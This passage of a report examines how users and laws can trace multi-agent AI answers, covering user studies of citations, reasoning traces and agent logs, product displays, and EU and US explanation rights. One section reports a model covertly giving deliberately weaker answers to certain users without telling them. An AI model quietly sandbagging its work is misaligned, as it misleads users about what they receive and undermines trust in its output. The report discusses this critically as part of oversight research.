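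### What a complete run record would settle

| Disputed question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI's agents open the pair's drafts? | The run record, with every page and file |
| When did OpenAI's agents start working with an outside force? | The run record, with outside timestamps |
| Did rumours influence the prompts that staff wrote? | The prompts, and the staff's own messages and notes |
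| Had OpenAI's model learned from the pair's Codex sessions? | Training records |

The run record would be most useful for answering the questions about access and timing. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so a log of their page requests would show whether they had opened Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. OpenAI says it offered to let Buckmaster and Alpöge see all of its prompts. But they would have had to trust that no prompts were missing, unless a witness had stored hashes from the start. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how OpenAI's work began.

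Human steering is harder to establish. OpenAI's record would show that staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result, as the company says they did. It wouldn't show what staff had heard about the pair's method unless staff wrote it into a prompt.

*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) asks whether a company can prove where a closed model's ideas came from, and notes that there is no evidence that the pair's private work trained the model. A run record can't show whether an idea came from training, because the idea would appear only as the output of a model call. OpenAI also moved its agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run, so investigators would need the training records for each version.

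Even if Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's drafts were in the training data, the model might have learned the method from their earlier papers. Testing this directly would mean retraining the model without the drafts and repeating the run many times, which would be extremely expensive.

Before researchers give unpublished work to an AI company, they can timestamp a hash of each draft. This would let them prove later that they had the result by that date, without having revealed it to anyone. The timestamp would not show whether the company's model learned the result from them.

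## Do people understand provenance, and does it help them catch errors?

Suppose the van company keeps a complete, unaltered record that the buyer can open with one click. The record will save the buyer 1,800 euros only if the buyer looks at the right part and concludes that the resale value is wrong.

Researchers who test displays of sources, reasoning and agents' steps measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

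- **Feeling informed:** The buyer says they understand how the product reached its answer.
- **Trusting:** The buyer says they believe the answer.
- **Checking:** The buyer opens the resale page or the steps of the purchase search.
- **Judging correctly:** The buyer rejects the advice when it is wrong and accepts it when it is right.

A display can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

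### How often people open sources

Most AI products offer provenance as links to sources, but people rarely follow them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing when there was a summary.

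The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the question, but they can't tell whether the summaries caused it. They also counted only the first three cited sources. People have little reason to check the source for a shop's closing time, so they may check more often before they spend 38,000 euros.

Most people don't open an answer's sources even when asked to assess the answer. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chat products and judge the accuracy of the answers, but did not mention the references. Students used ChatGPT's references most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with products whose references were less accurate.

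### Trust without checking

People can be influenced by a citation they never open. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one, and some saw five. For some participants, the citations linked to pages the software had found for other people's questions.

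Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations had no more effect than one. People hovered over a citation to see its address in just under 10% of answers with citations, and they rated those answers lower. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or lost trust because of what they saw.

The software produced even the relevant citations by sending each finished answer to a search engine and citing the pages that came back. These citations made people trust the answers more, although the chatbot hadn't used the pages to reach its answers.

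More detailed evidence can have the opposite effect. In the *PaperTrail* study, 26 NASA researchers edited drafts that a language model had written about four papers on Mars missions, and could ask a chatbot about the papers. In one version, clicking a sentence in the chatbot's answer showed the source passage. The other version compared the answer with the papers claim by claim and listed omissions in red.

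Trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the passages and 3.68 with the claims, but the researchers kept about as much of the drafts in both cases. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the drafts scored 0.73 with the passages and 0.75 with the claims, a difference that chance could explain.

This measure counts changed words, so someone who corrected one crucial number would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing. The experiment shows that lower trust didn't lead to more editing, but not whether people caught more errors. Participants found the detailed version harder to use, and it took about 90 seconds to process a new question. The analysis leaves out 12 of the 38 people who finished, some of whom said that delays had kept them from engaging with the evidence.

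### Evidence or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three passages that search software considered most relevant, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

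| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments that were correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If m is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, then:

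m = (share of answers accepted − share of judgments correct + 0.3) / 0.6

The three groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made very different kinds of mistakes. People who saw an explanation accepted nearly all the right answers, but also most of the wrong ones. They rated their trust in the AI's answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group with the full article.

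The explanations were biased because the researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. Participants, however, had read that a different AI would assess whether the answer was correct. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped them more.

Passages may leave out information that people need to judge an answer that combines several facts. People given the full article judged such answers most accurately, although their lead over people given passages wasn't statistically significant.

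### The false-trust experiment

The explanations in that study came after the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) also tested reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before it answers. Its 125 participants had finished high school, and each got eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them couldn't readily solve themselves. The AI's answer was right for half of the problems, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

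Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw either a full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
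| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The last two groups were equally accurate but made different mistakes, which precision and recall can describe. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people who saw the full trace would accept 75 of the right answers and 54 of the wrong ones. Their recall, the share of right answers they accept, is 75%. Their precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 75 out of 129, or about 58%.

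When shown arguments for and against an answer, people would accept about 68 right answers and 47 wrong ones. Recall falls to 68%, while precision rises slightly to 59%. When people see only the answer, recall is 60% and precision is about 53%.

Accepting the wrong advice would cost the van buyer 1,800 euros, while doubting good advice and checking it might take only half an hour. Arguments for and against the advice would therefore suit the buyer better than a trace, even though overall accuracy was the same with both.

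In Palod and colleagues' table, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People with a full trace accepted many more right answers than people with the answer alone, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. In their abstract, Palod and colleagues write that both traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right, but the table supports this less for traces than for one-sided explanations.

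"False trust", the researchers' term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% in the group with traces. So traces seem to have helped people recognise right answers without helping them reject wrong ones. But each group made only about 200 judgments, and the main text reports no significance tests, so the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

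The experiment also shows that a feeling of understanding can be a poor sign of real understanding or accurate judgment. People rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces, even though a separate model had written the arguments afterwards without access to the original reasoning. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they didn't find it helpful, they judged the answer correctly 66.7% of the time, partly because most of those answers were wrong and a confusing trace made people suspicious.

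### Reviewing an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use an agent's log, which is firmer evidence than written reasoning. Each study used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, and involved 12 employees of a large technology firm.

The standard display lists the agent's actions, with summaries and screenshots. In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, much as searcher B relied on an old resale page. Three people noticed, but none worked out the correct answer.

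The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers prepared by hand:

- **A flowchart** showed the agent's main steps. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers.
- **A cited explanation** had underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. People recognised 52%.
- **A specification** listed the requirements of the task, whether the agent had met them, and what it had assumed. People recognised 65%.

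The specification also took the longest to review, at almost nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for each of the others. Each design had its own three tasks, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the tasks were.

For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the standard display and linked each requirement and assumption to the matching log entries. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the standard one.

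The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
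| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The faster error-finding applies only to wrong answers that people correctly rejected. Across all answers, the effect on time was −0.29. Both intervals include zero, so the new display may not have saved any time. Many people also repeated the task in their own browser, which could have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays.

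The rise in misplaced confidence is the more worrying result. One possible cause is the green tick beside each completed requirement. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's log, so a requirement wrongly logged as met still got a tick. A company that built its display the same way would make the agent's mistakes look independently checked.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's approach made sense. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A sensible plan makes a correct answer more likely, but it is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly.

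The plan in the van run was also sensible, and a flowchart of it would look the same whether searcher B found a resale value of 14,000 euros or 11,000 euros.

People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the third study, most participants checked calculations, and some compared the text with the screenshots, but they missed errors in other parts of the task. The van buyer could confirm that 25,200 minus 24,000 is 1,200, which was never in doubt, and feel that they had checked the answer.

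### Why omissions are hard to see

A missing source is harder to notice than a wrong figure because the buyer has to know that it should be there, and nothing on the resale page mentions a newer price guide. Every participant in the third study thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

*PaperTrail* could mark omissions because its answers drew on four papers chosen in advance. An agent that searches the web has no fixed set of sources, but a company can still show some of what is missing, such as the pages that the agent's log records as having failed to load. The specification display could also mark a requirement as unknown when the agent had found no evidence for it, and one participant preferred the display for that reason.

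Neither method reveals sources that the agent never looked for. For common questions, a company could write down what kind of source it expects, such as a price guide less than six months old for any resale value, and warn the user when the run didn't include one.

### Taking part while the agent works

People may find it easier to follow an agent if they review its steps one at a time. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* with PISTA, a Microsoft Excel agent that pauses after each important change, explains it and shows the formula. The user can then ask a question or correct that step alone. Sixteen people did one task with PISTA and another with a version that worked without pausing and summarised the result at the end.

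With PISTA, people gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done, making 4.4 relevant points on average, compared with 2.9 without it. They felt more in control, and their corrections were about half as long because they didn't have to describe the whole task again. They also said they trusted PISTA more. But they completed about the same share of the work, 53% with PISTA and 50% without it. Sessions with PISTA revealed slightly more problems, 2.1 on average compared with 1.8. One participant said that greater trust made them feel less need to check thoroughly.

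The van buyer probably wouldn't want to approve all 11 steps of the run. But it might be worth pausing once, when the price guide failed to load, so the buyer could choose between trying again and using an older figure.

Experts often need to see the original material. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists analyse their own tissue images with Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific work. Eight had difficulty following the agent as it worked. All ten inspected images to assess the results, and four opened their data in an outside image viewer. One took 24 minutes to get a working view after a first attempt failed. Looking at the images was useful because the biologists knew the tissue and could see, for example, whether the software had drawn cell boundaries in the right places.

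Answers are harder to check when their sources are unclear. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers using language models to look for information. The participants had trouble when products didn't make clear which sources they had used, and when answers didn't match their sources.

### Comparing the displays

Diagrams can make a process easier to understand. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared raw reasoning traces with two kinds of interactive diagram in a study of 18 people. With either diagram, people understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort. But people can understand the steps and still miss an error in one of them. In the Magentic-UI study, the flowchart was the worst of the three short displays for finding errors.

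| Display | What it would show the van buyer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | All 11 steps, with the text of the pages | It contains the failed price guide | Few buyers would read far enough to find it |
| Flowchart | Two searches, a comparison and an answer | It is quick to understand | The sensible plan hides the old figure |
| Cited claims | 14,000 euros, with the passage from the resale page | The buyer can check the figure directly | It omits sources that the agent failed to open |
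| Stated assumptions | "This assumes the van will resell for 14,000 euros" | It points to the figure that needs checking | Software must recognise what the agent assumed |
| Plain-language questions | Answers to whatever the buyer asks | The buyer doesn't need to know how the log works | The buyer has to think of the right question |

A company can combine these displays. In the second Magentic-UI study, eight of the 12 participants ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, and the full log came first. When all 12 ranked the displays by overall preference, the log came last. People seem to want the log available without having to start with it.

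### Asking the record a question

A developer can search a provenance graph with a database query, but most users can't write one. If the buyer asks, "Did any source fail to load?", a language model can translate the question into a query.

1. The model turns the question into a query for failed page requests in this run.
2. The database runs the query on the log and returns the request for the price guide.
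3. The model writes a sentence about the result and links it to the log entry.

This is more reliable than asking searcher B, because the database either has an entry for a failed request or doesn't. But the model can still make mistakes in the first and third steps. For example, if it translated the question into a query for the pages that B read, the result would include the price and resale pages but not the guide. The product should show what it searched for, such as "page requests that failed during the purchase search", and let the buyer open the entries.

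People can struggle to know what to ask. In a preliminary study for PISTA, all eight participants wanted help deciding what to examine, so the finished version suggests questions at each step. In the main study, at most about half of the participants used these suggestions. In the second Magentic-UI study, three people thought that searching the log in plain language could help, while another worried that it would add ambiguity. None of these studies measured whether asking questions helps people catch more errors.

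### How far the results apply

The studies of agents' steps each had 10 to 16 participants, mostly technology workers, students or scientists. The larger experiments included ordinary users, but they tested citations, passages and explanations for single answers. None of the experiments tested a display of how several agents' findings became one answer. Such a display might be harder to follow, because the reader would also have to notice what was lost when one agent passed work to another.

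The experiments also differ from everyday use in how often the AI was wrong. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong so that people couldn't do well by accepting everything. If a product is wrong 5% of the time, a person who accepts every answer is right 95% of the time and has little reason to check. Participants also knew their task was to judge the answers, so people may well catch fewer errors in everyday use.

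### What the van buyer should see first

On this evidence, the buyer should see the weakest premise next to the advice, in a few lines:

> **Buying saves 1,200 euros if the van resells for 14,000 euros after five years.**
>
> The 14,000 comes from an old web page. A current price guide failed to load.
>
> If the van resells for less than 12,800 euros, leasing is cheaper.
>
> *Read the passage · Try the price guide again · Ask about this answer*

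The first line states the assumption, because people found the most errors with a display that listed assumptions. The second shows what the agents tried and failed to find. The third gives a reason to doubt the advice and shows how large an error would have to be to matter to the buyer. Ordinary software can calculate that threshold, because buying and leasing cost the same when 38,000 minus the resale value is 25,200. The first link opens the passage instead of an explanation of why it is reliable, and there is no green tick beside the answer.

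Arithmetic alone can't determine which premise to show, because an error of just over 1,200 euros in the purchase price or the cost of leasing would also reverse the advice. The resale value should come first because it is a forecast, its source is old, and the preferred source failed. Software can get the failed request from the log and often the date from the page, but someone has to write the rule that ranks these warnings.

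The names of the agents can wait for a second screen, along with the full log, because they matter mainly to developers.

Nobody has tested this design. The company could test it on people choosing a van, giving some the outdated figure and others the correct one. It would need to count how many people reject the wrong advice and how many accept the right advice, because a warning that made people reject all advice would catch every error but be useless.

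## What do products and laws let users see today?

Consumer research products usually show a plan before the work starts and citations when it ends. Coding products show much more of what happens in between, probably because programmers have to decide whether to keep the changes their agents make. The law gives people very little extra information for checking an answer, but quite a lot if an automated system has refused them a loan or a job.

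### What the main products show

ChatGPT's deep research tool proposes a plan that the user can edit. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the finished report has citations, a list of the sources used and a history of how the research progressed. Google says in *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* that Gemini also proposes an editable plan and shows its thoughts as it works. The French company Mistral has a similar tool in its Vibe product. In documentation now marked as legacy, Mistral describes live summaries of the searches and the reasoning.

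This documentation doesn't give the number of agents. Neither does Anthropic's *Use research on Claude*, although Anthropic's engineers had publicly described the research feature's agents a year earlier. OpenAI has disclosed more about the parallel agents it added to GPT-6 Pro in October 2026. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say users can open completed tasks to "see what each agent did".

Programmers who use Codex can switch between agents and read each one's work, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. They can also write a custom agent's instructions and choose its model, so they know both before the run starts.

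Claude Code's research command has an even more detailed display. Anthropic describes a progress view where users can open any agent to read its full prompt, result and recent tool calls. For each call, they can see the input, the start of the result and whether it failed. If the buyer had asked the van question there, they could have opened searcher B and found the failed request for the price guide.

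In the table, a dash means that the documentation doesn't cover the point, although the product may still show it.

| Product and date of documentation | Number of agents | Instructions and tool calls | Sources | Reasoning | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research (November 2026) | — | Editable plan, activity history | Citations and a list of sources | — | User can choose |
| ChatGPT with GPT-6 Pro (October 2026) | Separate tasks visible | What each agent did | — | — | User selects GPT-6 Pro |
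| Codex (June 2026) | One thread per agent | Users can open each thread | — | — | User can set one per agent |
| Claude Research (June 2026) | — | — | Citations | — | — |
| Claude Code research command (October 2026) | Shown for each phase | Full prompts, recent tool calls | Citations for each claim | — | The session's model, unless the user or script sets another |
| Gemini Deep Research (January 2026) | — | Editable plan | User chooses where to search | Thoughts shown during the run | User can choose on some plans |
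| Mistral Vibe (undated) | — | Editable plan, search summaries | Citations in the text | Shown during the run | — |

Companies that build products on another firm's models may not see the whole chain. In OpenAI's multi-agent feature for developers, every item in the record is labeled with an agent's name, and names such as "/root/reviewer/tester" show which agent created which. But OpenAI encrypts the messages between agents, including the brief that starts a subagent, and doesn't provide summaries of the agents' reasoning. If the van company used this feature, it could show the buyer that the planner created searcher B, but not what the planner told B to do.

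The company could partly solve this by giving its agents a tool for saving their findings. Its own software would run the tool and receive the findings as ordinary text.

### Anthropic's citation agent and what came after it

In the research system that Anthropic described in June 2025, the lead agent saves its plan outside its context window in case the window fills up. Once its subagents have found enough material, the lead agent passes their findings to a citation agent, which uses the documents and the report to decide where citations belong. The citations are therefore inferred from the texts rather than taken from a record of which sources the agents used.

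Anthropic's engineers could see more than users could. They used full traces to find out why agents had failed, for example when users complained that an agent had missed obvious information.

Anthropic still offered Research in June 2026, but its help page doesn't explain how the citations get into the text. The research command in Claude Code works differently. According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), the agents search in parallel and fetch sources, then try to refute the claims they found. The system writes a report with citations only after these checks. Separate agents do the checking because Claude tends to prefer its own findings when asked to judge them.

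Claude Code coordinates these agents with a script and saves it to a file for every run. Users can read the script, which serves as a recipe like those in scientific workflows. Most agent runs have no such recipe.

The report leaves out claims that fail the check. It lists a claim as unverified if the checking agents couldn't examine it, for instance because of a technical error. In the van example, there are several possible outcomes:

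- If the checking agent couldn't do its work, the report would list the resale value of 14,000 euros as unverified, and the buyer would have a warning.
- If the agent compared the figure with the same outdated page, the figure would pass.
- If the agent found 11,000 in a current guide, the report would drop the 14,000. The buyer would get better advice, but would have to open the agents' findings to learn that the sources had disagreed.

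### The Claude Code display dispute

In early 2026, version 2.1.20 of Anthropic's Claude Code began displaying lines such as "Read 3 files" while it worked, instead of the names of the files it had read. WXLCKNO objected in *Claude Code Update Removes File Path Visibility, Sparking User Backlash* that people were paying $200 a month for a tool that now hid its work. Other users asked Anthropic to restore the file names or at least add a setting to show them.

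A programmer who sees from a file name that an agent has opened last year's price table can stop it immediately, but the message "Read 3 files" doesn't reveal the mistake. Sawers (2026), in *Claude Code hid file-access data*, argues that developers need to know more about what agents are doing as the agents gain authority. He also reports that a new open-source tool for observing agents appeared after Claude Code hid this information.

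Anthropic responded by changing Claude Code's verbose mode to show the file names and putting more detailed output behind a keyboard shortcut. Some users still wanted a separate setting. The information remained available, so the dispute was about what to show by default. In the Magentic-UI study, participants wanted a full log for checking but didn't like it as their main display. Programmers may want file names on the main screen because the names are short and they already know what the files contain.

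### Which model gave the answer

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, software called a router chose a model for each request so users wouldn't have to pick one from a menu. Many users complained, and some suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the router and brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users. It also added "Fast" and "Thinking" settings that bypass the router, as iAfrica reports. OpenAI later withdrew the router for users of its free and Go plans but kept it for more expensive plans.

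Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Fortune that the router probably sent parts of some queries to different models, but couldn't confirm it. If it did, a label naming only one model would have been incomplete.

In 2025, OpenAI also tested a safety router that could send a single message about a sensitive or emotional topic to a stricter model. The Decoder reports that the switch became obvious only if users asked ChatGPT about it. Subscribers couldn't turn the routing off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

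At its launch in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected certain requests for help developing advanced AI. Anthropic disclosed this restriction in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Critics, including AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic, said that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff," and promised to make the restriction visible.

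A useful record would have needed to show both that Fable 5 wrote those answers and that Anthropic's software had weakened them. A label with only the model's name would have been accurate but would not have revealed the weakening.

Fable 5's safeguards now pass many blocked requests to an Opus model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, users see a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Companies that use Claude through its developer interface have to set up switching themselves, so they also decide what to tell their customers.

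The safeguards check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so a page that an agent opens can trigger a switch to another model even if the user's question was harmless. Anthropic describes a label on the response, but a label on the van answer might not show that searcher B changed models halfway through its search.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws on access and explanation expressly requires a company to name the agents behind an answer.

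| Law | Who may ask | About what | Must the answer name the agents? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects | The logic, significance and expected consequences | No | Since May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same person | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | No | Since May 2018 |
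| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Authorities, for the logs | Events recorded by a high-risk system | No | From December 2027 for credit systems |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Nobody has to ask | Whether a person is dealing with AI, and whether AI made certain content | No | Since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | In practice, probably from December 2027 |
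| California's privacy rules | A resident subject to a significant automated decision | The system's purpose and logic, and the outcome | No | From January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | A person who receives an unfavourable decision that a system materially influenced | The decision and the system's role | No | From January 2027 |

### Explanations under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful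 information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked how the assessment worked.

The Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that a company could instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that uses agents might have to rerun them with different data, perhaps many times, before it could say this truthfully.

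The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information that would endanger a trade secret. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person can see. A company therefore can't refuse to explain a decision merely because its agents' prompts are secret.

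A decision can still fall under these rules even if an employee approves it. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. If a bank rents a scoring agent and nearly always follows its recommendation, the firm that runs the agent may therefore owe the applicant an explanation.

Other parts of Article 15 apply even without an automated decision. A person can ask a company who received their data and, if the company has the information, where the data came from. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21), the Court ruled in 2023 that a company must normally identify the actual recipients. If a bank's planner sent an applicant's details to a search firm, the bank would have to name the firm, but not the firm's agents.

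Another 2023 case, *Pankki S* (C-579/21), concerned a bank's log of who had looked at a customer's data. The customer was entitled to know when and why the data had been viewed, but generally not the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions. The Court was partly protecting the employees' rights, a reason that doesn't apply to software. A court could therefore treat the names of AI agents differently, although this ruling doesn't require it to.

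### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies and authorities can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The article doesn't specify whether a credit system must record each agent, tool call or claim. However, systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features must record who verified the results.

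Under Article 19, the company that provides a high-risk system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for companies that use the system, and requires them to tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about those people. Banks keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law. Authorities can request logs from the provider, but these articles don't give individuals a right to read them.

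Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask the company that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The article treats the system as a whole, so a bank could describe the system's role without mentioning that it contained five agents. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply to credit systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products covered by other safety laws, such as machinery, from August 2, 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its original date of August 2, 2026. But it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which the amendment postponed, so people may not be able to use it before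 December 2027.

Article 50 covers many more products. Companies must design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The amendment gave companies a few more months to add these marks for systems already on the market. Some published text on matters of public interest also needs a visible notice, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. One label for the whole answer is enough, however many agents contributed.

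Since November 20, 2026, another EU law, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, has entitled consumers to a clear explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. It covers personal loans, but not a loan for a business van.

### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decisions, adopted in September 2025, cover systems that replace or substantially replace human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Companies already using these systems must comply by January 1, 2027. The rules don't apply if a person who understands the system's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the power to change the decision.

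A Californian can ask why the company used the system, how the system processed their information and how the company used its output. Unlike under the GDPR, the company can leave out trade secrets without first showing them to an authority or court. The state's privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks collect for personal loans under federal financial privacy law. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately gives credit applicants a right to the specific main reasons for a refusal.

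California's employment rules set a longer retention period than the AI Act. Employers have to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed its start to June 2026, and replaced it in May 2026. The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. A company must tell people when it uses an automated system for an important decision, such as one about a loan. If the result is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can ask for corrections to wrong personal data and for human review. Companies must also keep records for at least three years.

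### The van buyer

These laws give the van buyer almost no access to the run. The product only gave advice, and the buyer made the decision. A self-employed buyer in the EU could use the GDPR to request a copy of the questions and accounts they had uploaded. But the resale page contains no data about the buyer, so the GDPR doesn't entitle them to see it. A company buyer wouldn't have these rights, because the GDPR protects people.

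The buyer could sue and ask a court to order disclosure, as the publishers did with ChatGPT's logs, but that could easily cost more than the 1,800 euros the buyer lost. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. But they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not a purely financial loss like this one. The buyer therefore depends mainly on what the company behind the product chooses to show.

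### A person refused a loan

Suppose a self-employed courier in Vienna applies for a loan to buy a van. One of the bank's agents reads the application. A second agent, rented from a search firm, looks for unpaid debts and finds a 9,000-euro debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. A third agent recommends refusal, and the bank's software automatically rejects the application.

Under the GDPR, the courier can ask the bank for an explanation, the source of the data and the name of the search firm. The bank normally has a month to reply. A useful reply might be:

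> We refused the loan because a public register lists an unpaid debt of 9,000 euros under your name. Without that debt, we would have approved it.

This is enough for the courier to show that the debt belongs to someone else, have the record corrected and contest the decision, even though it names no agent. To write it, the bank would need a record linking the debt to the register entry and a test of what its agents would have recommended without the debt.

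The courier would have a harder time finding out why the bank made the mistake. The search firm's agent may have ignored a date of birth, or the bank's planner may never have sent one. The GDPR doesn't clearly entitle the courier to an answer, and the logs might be gone by the time they ask. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs won't apply to the bank's system until December 2027, and even then a courier who waited seven months could be too late.

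## Should users have a right to see the agent chain?

Current law lets the courier who was refused ask for an explanation, but it gives the van buyer almost nothing. Whether either should be entitled to more depends on what they would see, since "the agent chain" could mean a short list of names or thousands of pages of prompts and web text.

### Four rights and two people

People who want to see the chain may be asking for any of four rights.

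| Right | What the van buyer would get | What the refused courier would get |
|---|---|---|
| To know which agents took part, and whose they were | A planner, two searchers and a writer, with the company that runs each | The bank's two agents and the search firm's one |
| To see the sources and decisive steps behind a claim | The outdated resale page and the failed price guide | The register entry for the 9,000-euro debt, and the fact that it led to the refusal |
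| To obtain the full trace | Every prompt, page, message and tool call | The same, including details of the other person with the courier's name |
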